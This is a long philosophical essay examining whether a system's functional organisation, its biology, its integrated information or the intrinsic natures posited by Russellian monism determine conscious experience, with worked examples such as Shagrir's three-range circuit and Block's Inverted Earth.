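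**Criterion C2** requires that the system's parts constrain one another, so that changing one alters what the others do later. It also requires that interventions on the parts have effects characteristic of the mechanism, even if a different mechanism would give the same outputs in ordinary use. The metal strip in a thermostat passes C1 and bends predictably when warmed, but it fails C2 because it has only one relevant variable and so has no parts to constrain one another. A recording of brain activity also fails, because altering one moment of it leaves the rest unchanged. Neuroscientists apply a test of this kind to brains when they stimulate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse.

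Ma and Kanai then separate three tasks, or tiers, that they think their opponents run together.

| Tier | What needs settling | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Names for states | Voltages as musical notes or as stock prices | An interpreter's choice |
| (ii) | The system's boundary, its variables and the range of interventions | A brain area or a smaller population of neurons; firing rates or membrane potentials | A theorist's choice, subject to experiment |
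| (iii) | The grain, or level of detail | Fine or coarse groupings of states | The system's own responses, given tier (ii) and a measure |

They fully concede tier (i) to Lerchner. His melody example shows that names are arbitrary, and a theory that made experience depend on them would fail. Choices at tier (ii), however, can be mistaken. If a researcher divides a brain into the wrong parts, interventions on those parts will not have the predicted effects. At tier (iii), a theorist can compare levels of detail with a measure such as effective information, which is roughly how much we can tell about a system's next state from the state we have just put it in. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, uses a different measure.

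Lerchner could object that choosing a set of interventions already means choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a choice of interventions or grain, unlike a name, can be wrong about a system. This is a good answer to the charge that the choices are arbitrary, but it does not show that only one choice is right, nor do they claim it does. They say that the observer-independence of tier (iii) depends on a sound choice at tier (ii), and they claim no principle within the system itself for making that choice. They also say that which measure to use depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

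Their simplest application is a Hopfield network, in which connected nodes settle into stored patterns. We can make a tiny one from three switches, each either up or down, that update one at a time. If the other two switches agree, a switch takes their position; otherwise it stays where it is. All eight possible arrangements end with all three switches in the position that most of them started in. If we flip one switch when all are up, the other two push it back. If we flip two, the third goes down as well. Exchanging the words "up" and "down" changes none of this, so the pattern of pushes and corrections passes C1. It also passes both halves of C2, because the switches constrain one another and the network responds to interference in a distinctive way.

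Suppose someone replaces the network with a table of eight entries, each pairing a starting arrangement with its final arrangement. The table gives the same answers, but it has no switches that push one another back, and no halfway point at which someone could flip a switch and watch the others correct it. Ma and Kanai conclude that the table fails both halves of C2. Like any physical object, it has causes and effects of its own, but it lacks the organisation that produced the network's answers. This verdict is clearer than the one for simple automata, where Chalmers found it hard to stop a large enough lookup table from counting as an implementation of everything with the same inputs and outputs.

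Ma and Kanai's verdict on chatbots is narrower. Most chatbots use a transformer, a kind of neural network that produces text piece by piece, with a new pass of calculation through its layers for each piece. They say the activity in the layers does not continue as a process of its own. Only the stored text of the conversation, any external memory and the network's weights last. Because the system starts afresh with each session, they say it does not meet the requirement for mutually constraining parts from one session to the next, though they allow that a single pass may be highly organised. The verdict also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the stored text counts as part of the system, then something does last and change during a conversation, because the text affects the activity in the layers and that activity adds to the text. Whether this is the right kind of mutual constraint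 is a further question, but the boundary affects the answer, and boundaries belong to tier (ii).

### Two gates

The "and" gate that becomes an "or" gate when we exchange "true" and "false" is an easy case for all three accounts. For Chalmers, the gate implements both automata. Piccinini says that relabelling "does not alter how the system works or what it's capable of". For Ma and Kanai, the choice between "and" and "or" belongs to tier (i) and fails C1. We can state what is left with variables in place of names, as in the definition of state B:

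there are two voltage ranges, P and Q, such that the output is in P if both inputs are in P, and in Q otherwise

This is true of the gate under both readings. P is the high range, which one reading calls "true" and the other "false".

Block thinks there are facts about what a device computes, because such a gate cannot be read as "exclusive or". Schweizer replies that two acceptable readings are enough to make computation observer-relative, because nothing about the gate favours either. He is right if computing means computing "and" as opposed to "or". But a functionalist needs only the statement with P and Q, and no rival reading makes that statement false.

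Oron Shagrir devised a harder case, in which the groups change as well as their names. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes a version with three voltage ranges: low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4 volts) and high (5–6 volts).

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 medium | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | low | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | medium | medium | medium |
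| **Input 1 high** | medium | medium | high |

In both cases below, the lower group of voltages means 0 and the upper group means 1. If we group medium with high, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so the circuit computes "or". If we group medium with low, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". The difference comes from where we divide the voltages, not from swapping the labels, and Piccinini said this kind of choice was not arbitrary.

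Chalmers's definition does not allow every grouping of the three ranges, however. A third way to sort them into two groups puts low with high and leaves medium on its own. Two inputs from the low-and-high group then sometimes give an output in the same group and sometimes give medium. No rule that mentions only the groups can predict the output, so the definition excludes this grouping. It accepts the other two, along with the full description in terms of three ranges. These three descriptions do not conflict. The "and" and "or" descriptions each leave out information in the full table, but their values together determine the output range: it is low if both are 0, high if both are 1, and medium if only "or" is 1.

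Piccinini allows only a mechanism's immediate surroundings to help determine what it computes. In an animal, these extend no further than the sense receptors and muscle fibres. Shagrir's circuit drives a robot arm, which turns by up to 45 degrees when the output is low, by 45 to 90 degrees when it is medium, and by more than 90 when it is high. Fresco and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with the arm. If a medium turn counts as movement, the circuit computes "or", and if it doesn't, the circuit computes "and". A scientist who watched every input and every turn of the arm could not tell which function the circuit computed.

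Piccinini answers that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences they respond to. On this view, the circuit computes the full three-range function. Fresco and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since engineers can use a device for less than it can do, even if that is wasteful. They propose that when a circuit's workings don't determine what it computes, its function in a wider setting should, and they deny that any computation takes place outside a functional context.

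Both sides are asking which single computation the circuit performs, and that may well depend on what the circuit is for. But "function" can also mean a causal role, and in that sense the example is less puzzling. The arm responds differently to all three ranges, so the circuit has three types of state as long as it drives that arm. If we replace the arm with a lamp that comes on above 2.5 volts, the lamp lights at both medium and high, and the circuit acts as an "or" gate. With a lamp that comes on above 4.5 volts, it acts as an "and" gate. If we connect both lamps, the circuit acts as an "or" gate for one and an "and" gate for the other, and nobody has to choose between them. The wider mechanism can therefore determine how the circuit's states are grouped, but different parts of it can determine different groupings.

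The effective information favours three ranges too. Suppose we set each input at random, with the three ranges equally likely. Of the nine possible pairs, one gives low, one gives high and seven give medium, so the output carries

2 × (1/9) log₂ 9 + (7/9) log₂ (9/7) ≈ 0.99 bits

of information about the inputs. With either of the two-way groupings, and the two groups equally likely, one pair in four gives one output and three give the other, which comes to about 0.81 bits. The calculation gives everyone the same answer, but only for people who have already agreed to use this measure and to treat these inputs and outputs as the system.

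### Do boundaries and groupings still come from an observer?

Bishop and Nasuto think this last condition is fatal. They accept that mechanistic accounts improve on Putnam's functionalism, but say that someone still has to decide how to divide up the states, where the system ends, and which physical changes count as steps in a computation. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver require the parts of a good model to correspond to parts of the mechanism it models. Bishop and Nasuto think this makes the model accurate, but that it remains a description of the mechanism. Marcin Miłkowski holds that an evolved mechanism computes because of what it contributes to survival. They reply that natural selection does not single out one of the computational descriptions that fit the mechanism.

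They support this reply with the "and"/"or" gate, which shows only that names are arbitrary. Shagrir's circuit would support it better. Even if an animal survived because of such a circuit, we could not tell from that whether to divide the circuit's voltages into two groups or three.

Even so, it doesn't follow that functional organisation depends on an observer. A scientist may choose to describe Shagrir's circuit by dividing its voltages into two groups at 2.5 volts, but the output is above 2.5 volts whenever either input is, regardless of that choice. Similarly, choosing to describe a gas by its pressure doesn't make the gas laws depend on the person choosing.

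The metabolic account that Bishop and Nasuto prefer depends on a similar choice. An organism continually produces and maintains its own parts, so it has a boundary that nobody has to draw. But someone had to choose self-maintenance, out of all the physical properties of organisms, as the one that matters to consciousness. That choice does not make life observer-relative, and Ma and Kanai can argue that choosing effective information does not make it observer-relative either.

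The remaining difficulty is that a brain has several equally good descriptions, and more still if we vary where we draw its boundary. A person looking at a tomato seems to have one experience, but the organisations we can find in her differ in how much detail they include and in whether they include the retina or the spinal cord. Her brain minus a single neuron has an organisation too. If organisation determines experience, then either many of these overlapping systems have experiences, or something singles out one of them. Chalmers suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with an automaton. This allows for more than one mind, which is easier to accept for a computer running two programs than for a person looking at a tomato. The measures at tier (iii) might single out a level of detail, although different measures can pick different levels. Integrated information theory also applies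 its measure to boundaries, so that only the overlapping system with the most integrated information is conscious. That principle would leave a single experience, but it is contested. The organisation still does not depend on an observer, but a functionalist who wants one experience per person has to defend that principle or find another.

### From organisation to quality

Chalmers calls his account of implementation "the easy half". The harder half is to show that minds arise because of the properties that a computational description captures. Observer-independence does little to establish that. A brain's chemistry, temperature and mass are also observer-independent, but that is no reason to think its mass determines how red looks. If the defence against Searle and Lerchner succeeds, it removes one reason for ruling out functional organisation as what determines experience, but chemistry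 remains a candidate too.

Ma and Kanai say explicitly that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient, even together. The three switches satisfy both, and hardly anyone would suppose that the switches feel something when they settle. Theories of consciousness add further conditions, such as that a system must model itself or make information available throughout its parts, and each condition needs its own defence. Ma and Kanai also set aside the question of why any physical process should feel like anything, and they describe the claim that causal structure alone can identify the level relevant to consciousness as a commitment rather than a result.

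Bishop (2002) objects to the appeal to counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and Schweizer agrees with him that an experience happens at a particular time and that transitions the system never makes cannot affect what the experience is like. Functionalists can't just drop those transitions from their account, because Putnam's rock would then count again as having the right functional organisation. They have to explain how what a brain would have done can affect what a person feels now.

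The quality of an experience is more specific than anything in these accounts of implementation. Suppose that a person sees a ripe tomato and that her brain is in one of the states listed in an enormous table, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. The table gives what led to that state, what would follow from it, and how its parts affect one another. To conclude that the tomato looks red to her, and not green, we need a further premise that connects positions in the table with how things look, and no definition of implementation contains one.

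## The case that experience depends on what a system is physically

If a state's position in a table doesn't determine how a tomato looks to someone, perhaps whatever occupies that position does. This view doesn't depend on Lerchner's mapmaker argument, because a system's organisation could exist without an observer and still not determine what an experience is like.

Defenders of this view disagree about what experience depends on, if not functional organisation. Biological views tie it to living processes, and integrated information theory ties it to the causal powers that a system's physical parts have over one another. Russellian monists think it belongs to something that physics doesn't describe. A functionalist can ask all of them whether the physical account contains anything besides a more detailed description of organisation. We can call this the symmetry objection.

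### Living matter

Searle called his view biological naturalism. According to Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Searle takes conscious states to be higher-level features of the brain's biology that cannot be reduced to lower-level ones. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have feelings. He allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, but left it to neuroscience to find out which powers those are.

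In a recent paper, summarised in the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block suggests that the brain's computational processes fill certain causal roles by means of underlying "subcomputational" biological processes. Theories of consciousness usually treat this biology as replaceable, and Block thinks they neglect the possibility that it is necessary. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, quotes Block's remark that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. Block admits that somebody could call the underlying processes computational too, but he replies that if we keep going down we will reach something that isn't. If we go down as far as electrons, however, we reach something that neurons and transistors share, so Block needs a level that is below computation but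 still differs between a brain and a chip.

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals, and that the brain keeps revising this guess to reduce its prediction errors. Some guesses are about the outside world. Others are about the body's condition and serve mainly to regulate it, as when blood pressure rises to stop us fainting as we stand up. Seth thinks these different purposes explain why experiences differ in what they are like. Vision presents objects in space because it serves to find out what is there, whereas emotions feel good or bad because they serve to keep the body within safe limits.

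He then argues that regulation extends down to individual cells. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and some of their spikes seem to protect them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a single spike can both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. Cells also continually rebuild their own parts and the membrane around them, unlike a factory, which makes cars but not itself. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth concludes that what a self-producing system is cannot be separated from what it does.

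Bishop and Nasuto put more weight on what an organism has at stake. A hungry animal will die if it doesn't eat, so its hunger matters to it whether or not anybody interprets it as hungry. They borrow a more exact condition, closure to efficient causation, from the biologist Robert Rosen. Enzymes build an organism's molecules, but enzymes wear out, so something must build the enzymes, and something must build that. An organism meets the condition because everything that does this building is made inside it, whereas a robot's parts are made in a factory.

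Bishop and Nasuto think living tissue alone is not enough. Nasuto and colleagues grew rat neurons on an array of electrodes and used them to steer a small robot. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding, which they attribute to the lack of a whole organism around the neurons. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, since a functionalist wouldn't expect a dish of neurons to have the organisation of a rat's brain either.

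### What metabolism adds

Metabolism is something a system does. The system takes in energy and materials and uses them to build and repair itself. A functionalist can therefore ask why a sufficiently detailed functional description couldn't include metabolism.

The answer depends on whether biology matters indirectly or directly, a distinction made in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). On an indirect view, doing a certain job makes a system conscious, and only a certain biological mechanism can do that job. If something else could do it, that thing would be conscious too. On a direct view, consciousness requires the mechanism itself, so something else that did the same job would not be conscious. Pelczar attributes an indirect view to Rosa Cao and a direct one to Block. Both views could satisfy the "biological requirement" that Bradford Saad formulates in *In Search of A Biological Crux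 for AI Consciousness*, namely that the laws of nature, at least, prevent anything without biological states from being conscious.

Indirect views are functionalist about experience. Seth describes a weak form of his position on which consciousness depends on factors like electromagnetic fields and the fine timing of events, which perhaps only living systems can get right. This conflicts with the idea that any computer could produce consciousness, but it is compatible with the idea that a detailed enough functional description determines what an experience is like.

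Bishop and Nasuto mean something stronger, but Rosen's closure is an awkward choice. He defined it mathematically, as a pattern of what produces what, without reference to carbon or proteins. Bishop and Nasuto stress a proof by his student Aloisius Louie that closure is all-or-nothing, and they infer that no accumulation of mechanical parts can add up to it. Other theorists dispute that closure lies beyond computation, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable expression of it. Whether or not closure is computable, a pattern of production is a kind of organisation. Bishop and Nasuto also say that each particular experience is identical to some particular physical process, and that we can find out whether a system is conscious by checking whether it contains "the relevant process". But when they specify the relevant processes, they return to self-production,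 and they allow that something non-biological might have it.

Those who tie experience to metabolism have one good reply, which is that metabolism requires real molecules and real energy, whereas the states in a machine table can be anything with the right causes and effects. A computer simulating a cell builds no proteins, and it would keep running while its own chips wore out. Metabolism is like Searle's carburettor, which has to produce a particular physical effect. It therefore supplies something that an abstract functional description lacks. But nothing about rebuilding one's own proteins explains why doing so should feel like anything, and the machine table leaves functionalists with the same gap.

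The gap is wider for particular qualities. When a person looks at a ripe tomato and then an unripe one, her visual neurons are alive and metabolise in much the same way both times. As far as anyone knows, the important difference is which neurons fire and what they connect to, which is a difference of organisation. Even Seth's explanation of why emotions feel good or bad appeals to what the brain's predictions are for. It may be that living matter makes experience possible, while organisation determines whether the tomato looks red or green.

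### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory in 2004, works in the opposite direction from most neuroscientists, starting with features he thinks every experience must have and then asking what a physical system would need in order to have them. One such feature is that an experience exists for the person who has it, not just for onlookers. Tononi takes the physical counterpart of this to be a system's causal power over itself, so that its present state makes a difference to its own past and future states. He calls this intrinsic existence, by which he means that the power holds without an observer and concerns only what is inside the system. The power is still relational, because it consists entirely of what the parts do to one another.

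An experience is also unified, so the theory requires that the system be more than a collection of separate parts. Two switches, P and Q, and a pressure pad can illustrate this. At each tick, P takes Q's previous position. Q takes P's previous position, or the opposite if there is pressure on the pad. A lamp is on whenever Q is up.

To measure integration, we cut the influence of some parts on the others and see how much difference this makes. If P no longer affects Q, then Q's next position is a coin toss, even if we know whether there is pressure on the pad. The cut has cost one bit of information. Cutting the influence of Q on P costs one bit too. A system is only as integrated as its weakest point, so we take the least costly cut, and for this pair the answer is one bit. (The theory's own measure is more complicated, but it follows the same idea.)

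If we add a third switch, R, which copies Q and affects nothing, the three switches together score zero, because cutting R's influence on the other two changes nothing. P by itself also scores zero, since it has no effect on itself. The pair P and Q scores highest among these overlapping systems, so under the theory's exclusion rule it alone is conscious.

The same rule selects a level of detail. We could describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or whole regions, and in steps of a thousandth or a tenth of a second. The theory assigns a score to every choice and, as Ma and Kanai explain, selects the single level at which the cause-effect structure is maximal. This is how it would get a single experience from the many organisations in a person's head.

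The score measures how much consciousness there is, while what the experience is like depends on the cause-effect structure. This structure consists of all the causes and effects that the parts specify, singly and in combination, and how these overlap. The theory identifies the experience with this structure, so a different structure is a different experience. Because the structure includes what the parts would do, a silent neuron contributes to an experience as long as it could have fired. If a drug disables the neuron, the experience changes, even though the neuron was silent before and after. Tononi therefore rejects the principle, which Bishop and Schweizer defend, that transitions a system never makes cannot affect what it feels.

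### Two lamps and the unfolding argument

On this theory, two systems that behave identically can differ in experience. Suppose we replace P and Q with a row of 98 switches. The first records whether there is pressure on the pad, and each of the others copies the switch before it, so the record of each press moves along the row. A final switch controls the lamp. It takes input from the pad and every second switch in the row, and goes up if an odd number of them register a press. If all the switches start down, this lamp matches the original one for the first 100 ticks, whatever anyone does to the pad.

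Influence in the row travels only one way, so wherever we divide the row, cutting the influence of the later switches on the earlier ones changes nothing. The row's integrated information is therefore zero. The theory implies that the row has no experience, whereas P and Q have a very small one. The same is true of any network without loops, however intelligently it behaves. Conversely, Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a big enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing of interest. Tononi replied that the grid would be conscious.

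In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned the first of these results into an objection. We can "unfold" any network that has loops, replacing it with a longer one that has none and gives the same responses over any limited period, as the row of switches does. If we unfolded a person's brain, she would still say that the tomato looks red, press the same buttons in every experiment and complain of the same pains. Scientists rely on reports and behaviour of this kind to find out whether somebody is conscious. If they believe the unfolded person, integrated information theory is false. If they don't believe her, no report could count against the theory, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that it is not scientific.

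Defenders reply that scientists can test the theory on ordinary people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then extend it to stranger cases. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but people who lose it remain conscious, which the theory explains by the cerebellum's lack of large-scale loops. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) sent magnetic pulses into the cortex and found that the electrical response was more complex in people who were awake than in people deeply asleep or under anaesthesia. These results fit the theory, but they also fit most forms of functionalism, because the cerebellum and the anaesthetised cortex also differ from a waking cortex in their functional organisation.

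The other main reply is that the unfolding argument proves too much. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in 2021 that a version of it applies to any theory whose predictions about experience can change while the reports stay the same. Chalmers's functionalism is one of these, since he denies that a giant lookup table would have a person's organisation just because it behaved like a person. The argument doesn't apply to Pelczar's functionalism, because he thinks any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has a mind like yours, whatever happens in between. I think this reply succeeds. The unfolding argument shows that reports can't settle everything, but someone who thinks inner organisation matters can't use it against Tononi.

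### Is cause-effect structure anything more than organisation?

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) contrasts integrated information theory with functionalism on the usual ground that the theory requires a physical causal structure that conventional computers lack. A computer that simulates the two switches, P and Q, has a processor, a memory and a clock, which affect one another quite differently from how the switches do. For Tononi, experience depends on this hardware, not on the switches it simulates.

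But a cause-effect structure is a set of facts about what each part would do to the others, and Chalmers's combinatorial automata are made of the same sort of facts. If we built P and Q from brass and then from silicon, the structure would be the same, and so would the experience. The theory adds to ordinary functionalism a rule about which parts, boundaries and level of detail to use. Functionalists need some such rule, so the addition is valuable, but it doesn't take us from organisation to something of another kind. The symmetry objection therefore succeeds here, since anyone puzzled about why a place in a table should look red has the same reason to be puzzled about why a web of causes and effects should.

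The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch (2019) has pointed out that the rule also has a strange consequence. Suppose surgeons add more and more connections between two people's brains. At some point the combined system scores higher than either brain. By exclusion, the two people then stop being conscious and a single new subject takes their place, although the last connection changed hardly anything inside either brain. The theory starts from the claim that experience is intrinsic, but Mørch argues that exclusion makes whether a brain is conscious depend partly on what surrounds it.

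### What physics leaves out

Russellian monists accept the symmetry objection and extend it to the whole of physics. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. To have negative charge is to attract some things and repel others. To have mass is to resist being pushed and to attract other masses. Physicists define each property by what it does to things that have further properties, which they define in the same way. (Max Newman soon objected that if all we know is structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are.)

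Russellian monists argue that whatever stands in these relations must have some nature of its own. Physics doesn't describe that nature, but we each seem to know one thing, our own experience, by more than its effects. Russellian monists therefore propose that the nature of matter is experience, or something from which experience arises. According to the panpsychist version, even an electron has some extremely simple experience. According to panprotopsychism, an electron's nature is not itself experience but can help make up experience when matter is arranged in the right way.

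Of the three accounts, only this one makes the quality of an experience strictly non-relational, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to it. It concerns what has the organisation, so it doesn't compete with descriptions of the organisation itself. It also allows the feeling of pain to affect behaviour. If things attract and repel because of their natures, then the hurt of pain can be part of what moves a hand away from a flame. However, no experiment could detect these natures separately, since any instrument would respond only to what they do. The reasoning also depends on a premise that some philosophers of physics reject. James Ladyman and Don Ross, for example, think the world may consist only of structure.

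Russellian monism gives less reason than we might expect to favour brains over machines. Neurons and silicon chips are made of the same kinds of particles, electrons and quarks, which presumably have the same natures wherever they are. So if a brain feels pain and a chip doesn't, the difference has to come from how the particles are arranged. Chalmers can therefore take Russellian monism seriously and still hold that organisation determines which experiences a system has. If both views are right, a functional description would determine what an experience is like only given the natures that matter actually has. In a world with the same physics but different natures, red could look different to a system that fits the same description.

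### The combination problem

William James described the main difficulty in 1890. If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, he wrote, then however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, if every particle in a person's brain had its own tiny experience, it wouldn't follow that there was also one large experience of a tomato. William Seager later named this the combination problem.

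The panpsychist faces several problems. It is hard to conceive how her mind could be made of smaller minds, since each of them has its own point of view and none has hers. Physics has only a few kinds of fundamental particle, but experience includes colours, smells, itches and moods, and it isn't obvious how so few basic qualities could combine to make so many. Her visual experience also seems smooth and simple, with no trace of the billions of neurons that the panpsychist says it is made of.

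Philip Goff has suggested that a special relation bonds small subjects into large ones, and that we don't notice it in physics because physics describes only how things behave. His proposal makes combination possible but doesn't explain how it happens. Other philosophers suppose that the universe has a single experience of which ours are fragments, but then they have to explain how one mind contains many. Panprotopsychists don't have to combine minds, but they do have to explain how things without experience produce it, which is close to the puzzle that made people dissatisfied with ordinary physicalism.

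Any of these answers also has to say which collections of particles combine. A brain's particles apparently do and a sand dune's don't, although both contain plenty of matter. The natural candidates for the difference are how integrated the parts are or how they process information, and Mørch has considered using Tononi's exclusion rule to identify which collections combine. So the Russellian monist also needs an account of organisation. The natures might supply the ingredients of a quality, but on this view organisation determines whether anyone experiences it, and probably how the ingredients mix.

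### What evidence could separate organisation from physical make-up?

Bishop and Nasuto report an argument by N. Ganesh, from his essay *The Meta-Problem of Computational Functionalism* (2026), that we cannot decide between these views on the available evidence. Everything we confidently count as conscious has a brain-like organisation and is made of living tissue. Because these two factors always vary together (statisticians call them perfectly collinear), the data cannot show which is responsible for consciousness. Ganesh argues that citing a conscious robot would not show that tissue doesn't matter, because nobody has observed the robot's consciousness. People infer it by assuming that the right computation is enough, which is the claim in dispute.

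The confounding is real, though it isn't quite complete once we include cases in which experience seems to be absent.

| | Living tissue | No living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| **Organised like a waking brain** | People who are awake: experience | No agreed case |
| **Not organised like one** | Deep anaesthesia: apparently no experience | Rocks: presumably no experience |

An anaesthetised brain is alive, so life alone does not produce experience, and a loss of organisation seems to remove it. But Seth describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If Lane is right, anaesthesia changes the brain's metabolism as well as its organisation, so comparing anaesthetised and awake brains does not isolate the effect of organisation.

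According to Bishop and Nasuto, Ganesh goes further and argues that a careful observer with these data would always end up a computational functionalist, even if the view were false. That doesn't follow from collinearity, which leaves both hypotheses equally well supported, so the observer would need some other reason to prefer one, such as its simplicity. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that functionalists must now produce independent evidence that computation is enough, though the same data don't independently support their own claim that metabolism is necessary.

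To separate the two, we would need a system that fits the empty cell in the table and a way to tell whether it has experiences. Engineers might one day build such a system, but the second requirement is harder to meet. A system with a person's organisation would make the same reports as a person whether or not it felt anything, so a direct biological view and a functionalist one would predict the same words from it.

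Indirect views are easier to test. Seth mentions measures of causal closure, which show whether events at a higher level depend on lower-level details that the higher-level description leaves out. A well-made computer has this closure by design, so we can predict what a program will do without knowing about the electrons. If neuroscientists found that the firing of neurons was closed in the same way, metabolic detail would add nothing to predictions of what a brain does, and it would be hard to argue that only living tissue could do the same things. If they found no closure at any level above the chemistry, a functional description would have to include the chemistry. On the direct view, neither result would establish whether the chemistry makes a difference to how red looks.

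*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues, without experiments, that complex and sophisticated beings have probably arisen many times in the universe, in many different materials. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only those made of our material were conscious, just as it would have been if the Earth had been at the centre of everything. This is a reasonable argument against tying experience to carbon or to our particular neurotransmitters. It has less force against Seth or Bishop and Nasuto, because alien organisms would presumably also feed, repair themselves and die. It also gives no reason to think that two systems with the same organisation would see the same red, since the beings it describes might have experiences very unlike ours.

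## The case that there is no further quality for a description to miss

Someone who thinks that organisation can't determine how red looks will want to know what does. Deflationists first ask what a functional description is supposed to leave out.

Part of the dispute is about the word "qualia", which philosophers use for the qualities of experience. Block writes in *Qualia* that nobody could deny qualia exist if the word only means what it is like to see, hear or feel pain, and that the controversy is over whether we can characterise them in terms of function, thought or representation. But many philosophers mean more by the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Jackson used it for features that physical information leaves out, and Dennett for properties that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehended. A person can reject all the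 properties Dennett lists and still agree that tomatoes look red.

Some deflationists have said that the quality belongs to the things we experience, others that it is a functional or physical property under another name, and others that we only believe it exists.

### The colour belongs to the tomato

Suppose a flash bulb leaves Bertie with a green after-image. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green, so if he is experiencing a green thing, that thing seemingly can't be physical. Representationalists reply that Bertie's visual system represents a green blob in the room, though no such blob exists. The blob is green in the way that Pegasus has wings, so nothing in Bertie's head has to be green.

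The best-known argument for this view comes from Gilbert Harman's *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (1990). Harman imagines Eloise looking at a tree. All the colours she experiences seem to belong to the tree and its surroundings, and none seems to be a feature of her experience. He predicts that if we look at a tree and try to attend to our experience, we will find only more features of the tree, including its position relative to us. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because we seem to look straight through the experience to the tree.

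Harman thinks his opponents confuse the properties of a representation with those of the thing it represents. The unicorn in a painting has four legs and a horn, but the painting is made of pigment and canvas. Similarly, when Eloise sees a red tomato, the redness belongs to the tomato, and her brain state only represents it. A functional description of Eloise has to account only for the brain state. Harman uses this distinction against three familiar arguments: that we are directly aware of intrinsic features of experience, that a person blind from birth could know the function of vision without knowing what red is like, and that two people might see colours inverted relative to each other.

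The distinction also suggests why red seems non-relational. We see redness as something a surface simply has. But representing redness is a relation between a brain state and a colour, so the simplicity of the colour is no evidence that the experience itself has a non-relational property.

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye built a theory of phenomenal character on this idea, holding that what it is like to see red consists in representing red in a certain way. The way matters because the word "rouge" also represents red, and a word has no experiences. Tye requires the representation to be "poised" to affect what a person believes and wants, and to be non-conceptual, so that she can see a shade she has no concept of. Dretske requires it to come from a sensory system whose function is to supply that sort of information.

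Transparency alone does not show that experience has no further quality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument needs two premises: that introspection would reveal any further quality of an experience, and that it reveals none. Critics reject the second premise. When a short-sighted person takes off her glasses, a tree looks blurred, but she doesn't take the tree to be fuzzy, so the blur seems to belong to her seeing. Tye answers that a blurred view represents less, because it doesn't represent exactly where the tree's edges are, whereas a clear view of a fuzzy painting represents its edges as fuzzy.

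Pain is a harder case. Representationalists say that a pain represents a disorder in some part of the body, but "there is something wrong behind the left eye" hardly captures what is awful about a headache. William Lycan therefore says that a headache's throbbing is represented content, while its awfulness consists of functional features, such as the distraction the headache causes and the wish for it to stop. Morphine can remove the awfulness and leave the throbbing, which supports separating the two. But a critic can say that we want a headache to stop because it is awful, so its awfulness does not consist in that wish.

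### Inverted Earth

If phenomenal character is represented content, it depends on whatever determines that content, which on many theories includes a person's surroundings or history. Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment, which Speaks (2007) discusses in *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*, shows a drawback of combining such a theory with representationalism.

On Inverted Earth, everything has the complement of its colour on Earth. The sky is yellow and the grass is red. People there call the sky "blue", but in their language "blue" means yellow. One night, scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, dye your skin to match, and leave you on Inverted Earth in place of your double. Because the lenses cancel out the inversion, you notice no difference when you wake up.

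On your first day you wrongly think the sky is blue. But Block thinks after fifty years among these people and things, your thoughts and perceptions will be about the colours that are really there. He borrows an analogy from Martin Davies. If you moved to a place where Margaret Thatcher had a twin, you would at first mistake the twin for Thatcher, but eventually your thought "that's her" would be about the twin.

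| | At home | First day on Inverted Earth | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | Blue | Yellow | Yellow |
| Signal from your eyes | The usual one | The usual one | The usual one |
| What your experience represents | Blue | Blue, mistakenly | Yellow |
| How the sky looks, according to Block | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| How it looks if character follows content | Blue | Blue | Yellow |

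Block concludes that phenomenal character isn't represented content, since the content has changed while the sky looks the same. A representationalist could allow that some changes in content make no difference to character, but as Speaks points out, this is a large change in the kind of content that is supposed to affect character.

Dretske, Tye and Lycan have defended phenomenal externalism, which gives the answer in the last row of the table, that the look of the sky changes too. Bain argues in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* that anyone who takes colours to be objective properties of things needs externalism about colour experience. On this view, after fifty years your brain might be exactly as it would have been if you had stayed at home, yet you could see the sky as a different colour. A functional description would therefore have to include the planet, and perhaps several decades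 of history, to determine what you experience. The difference between two people with identical brains would lie partly outside their heads, but it could still be observer-independent, provided that brain states have contents without an interpreter's help.

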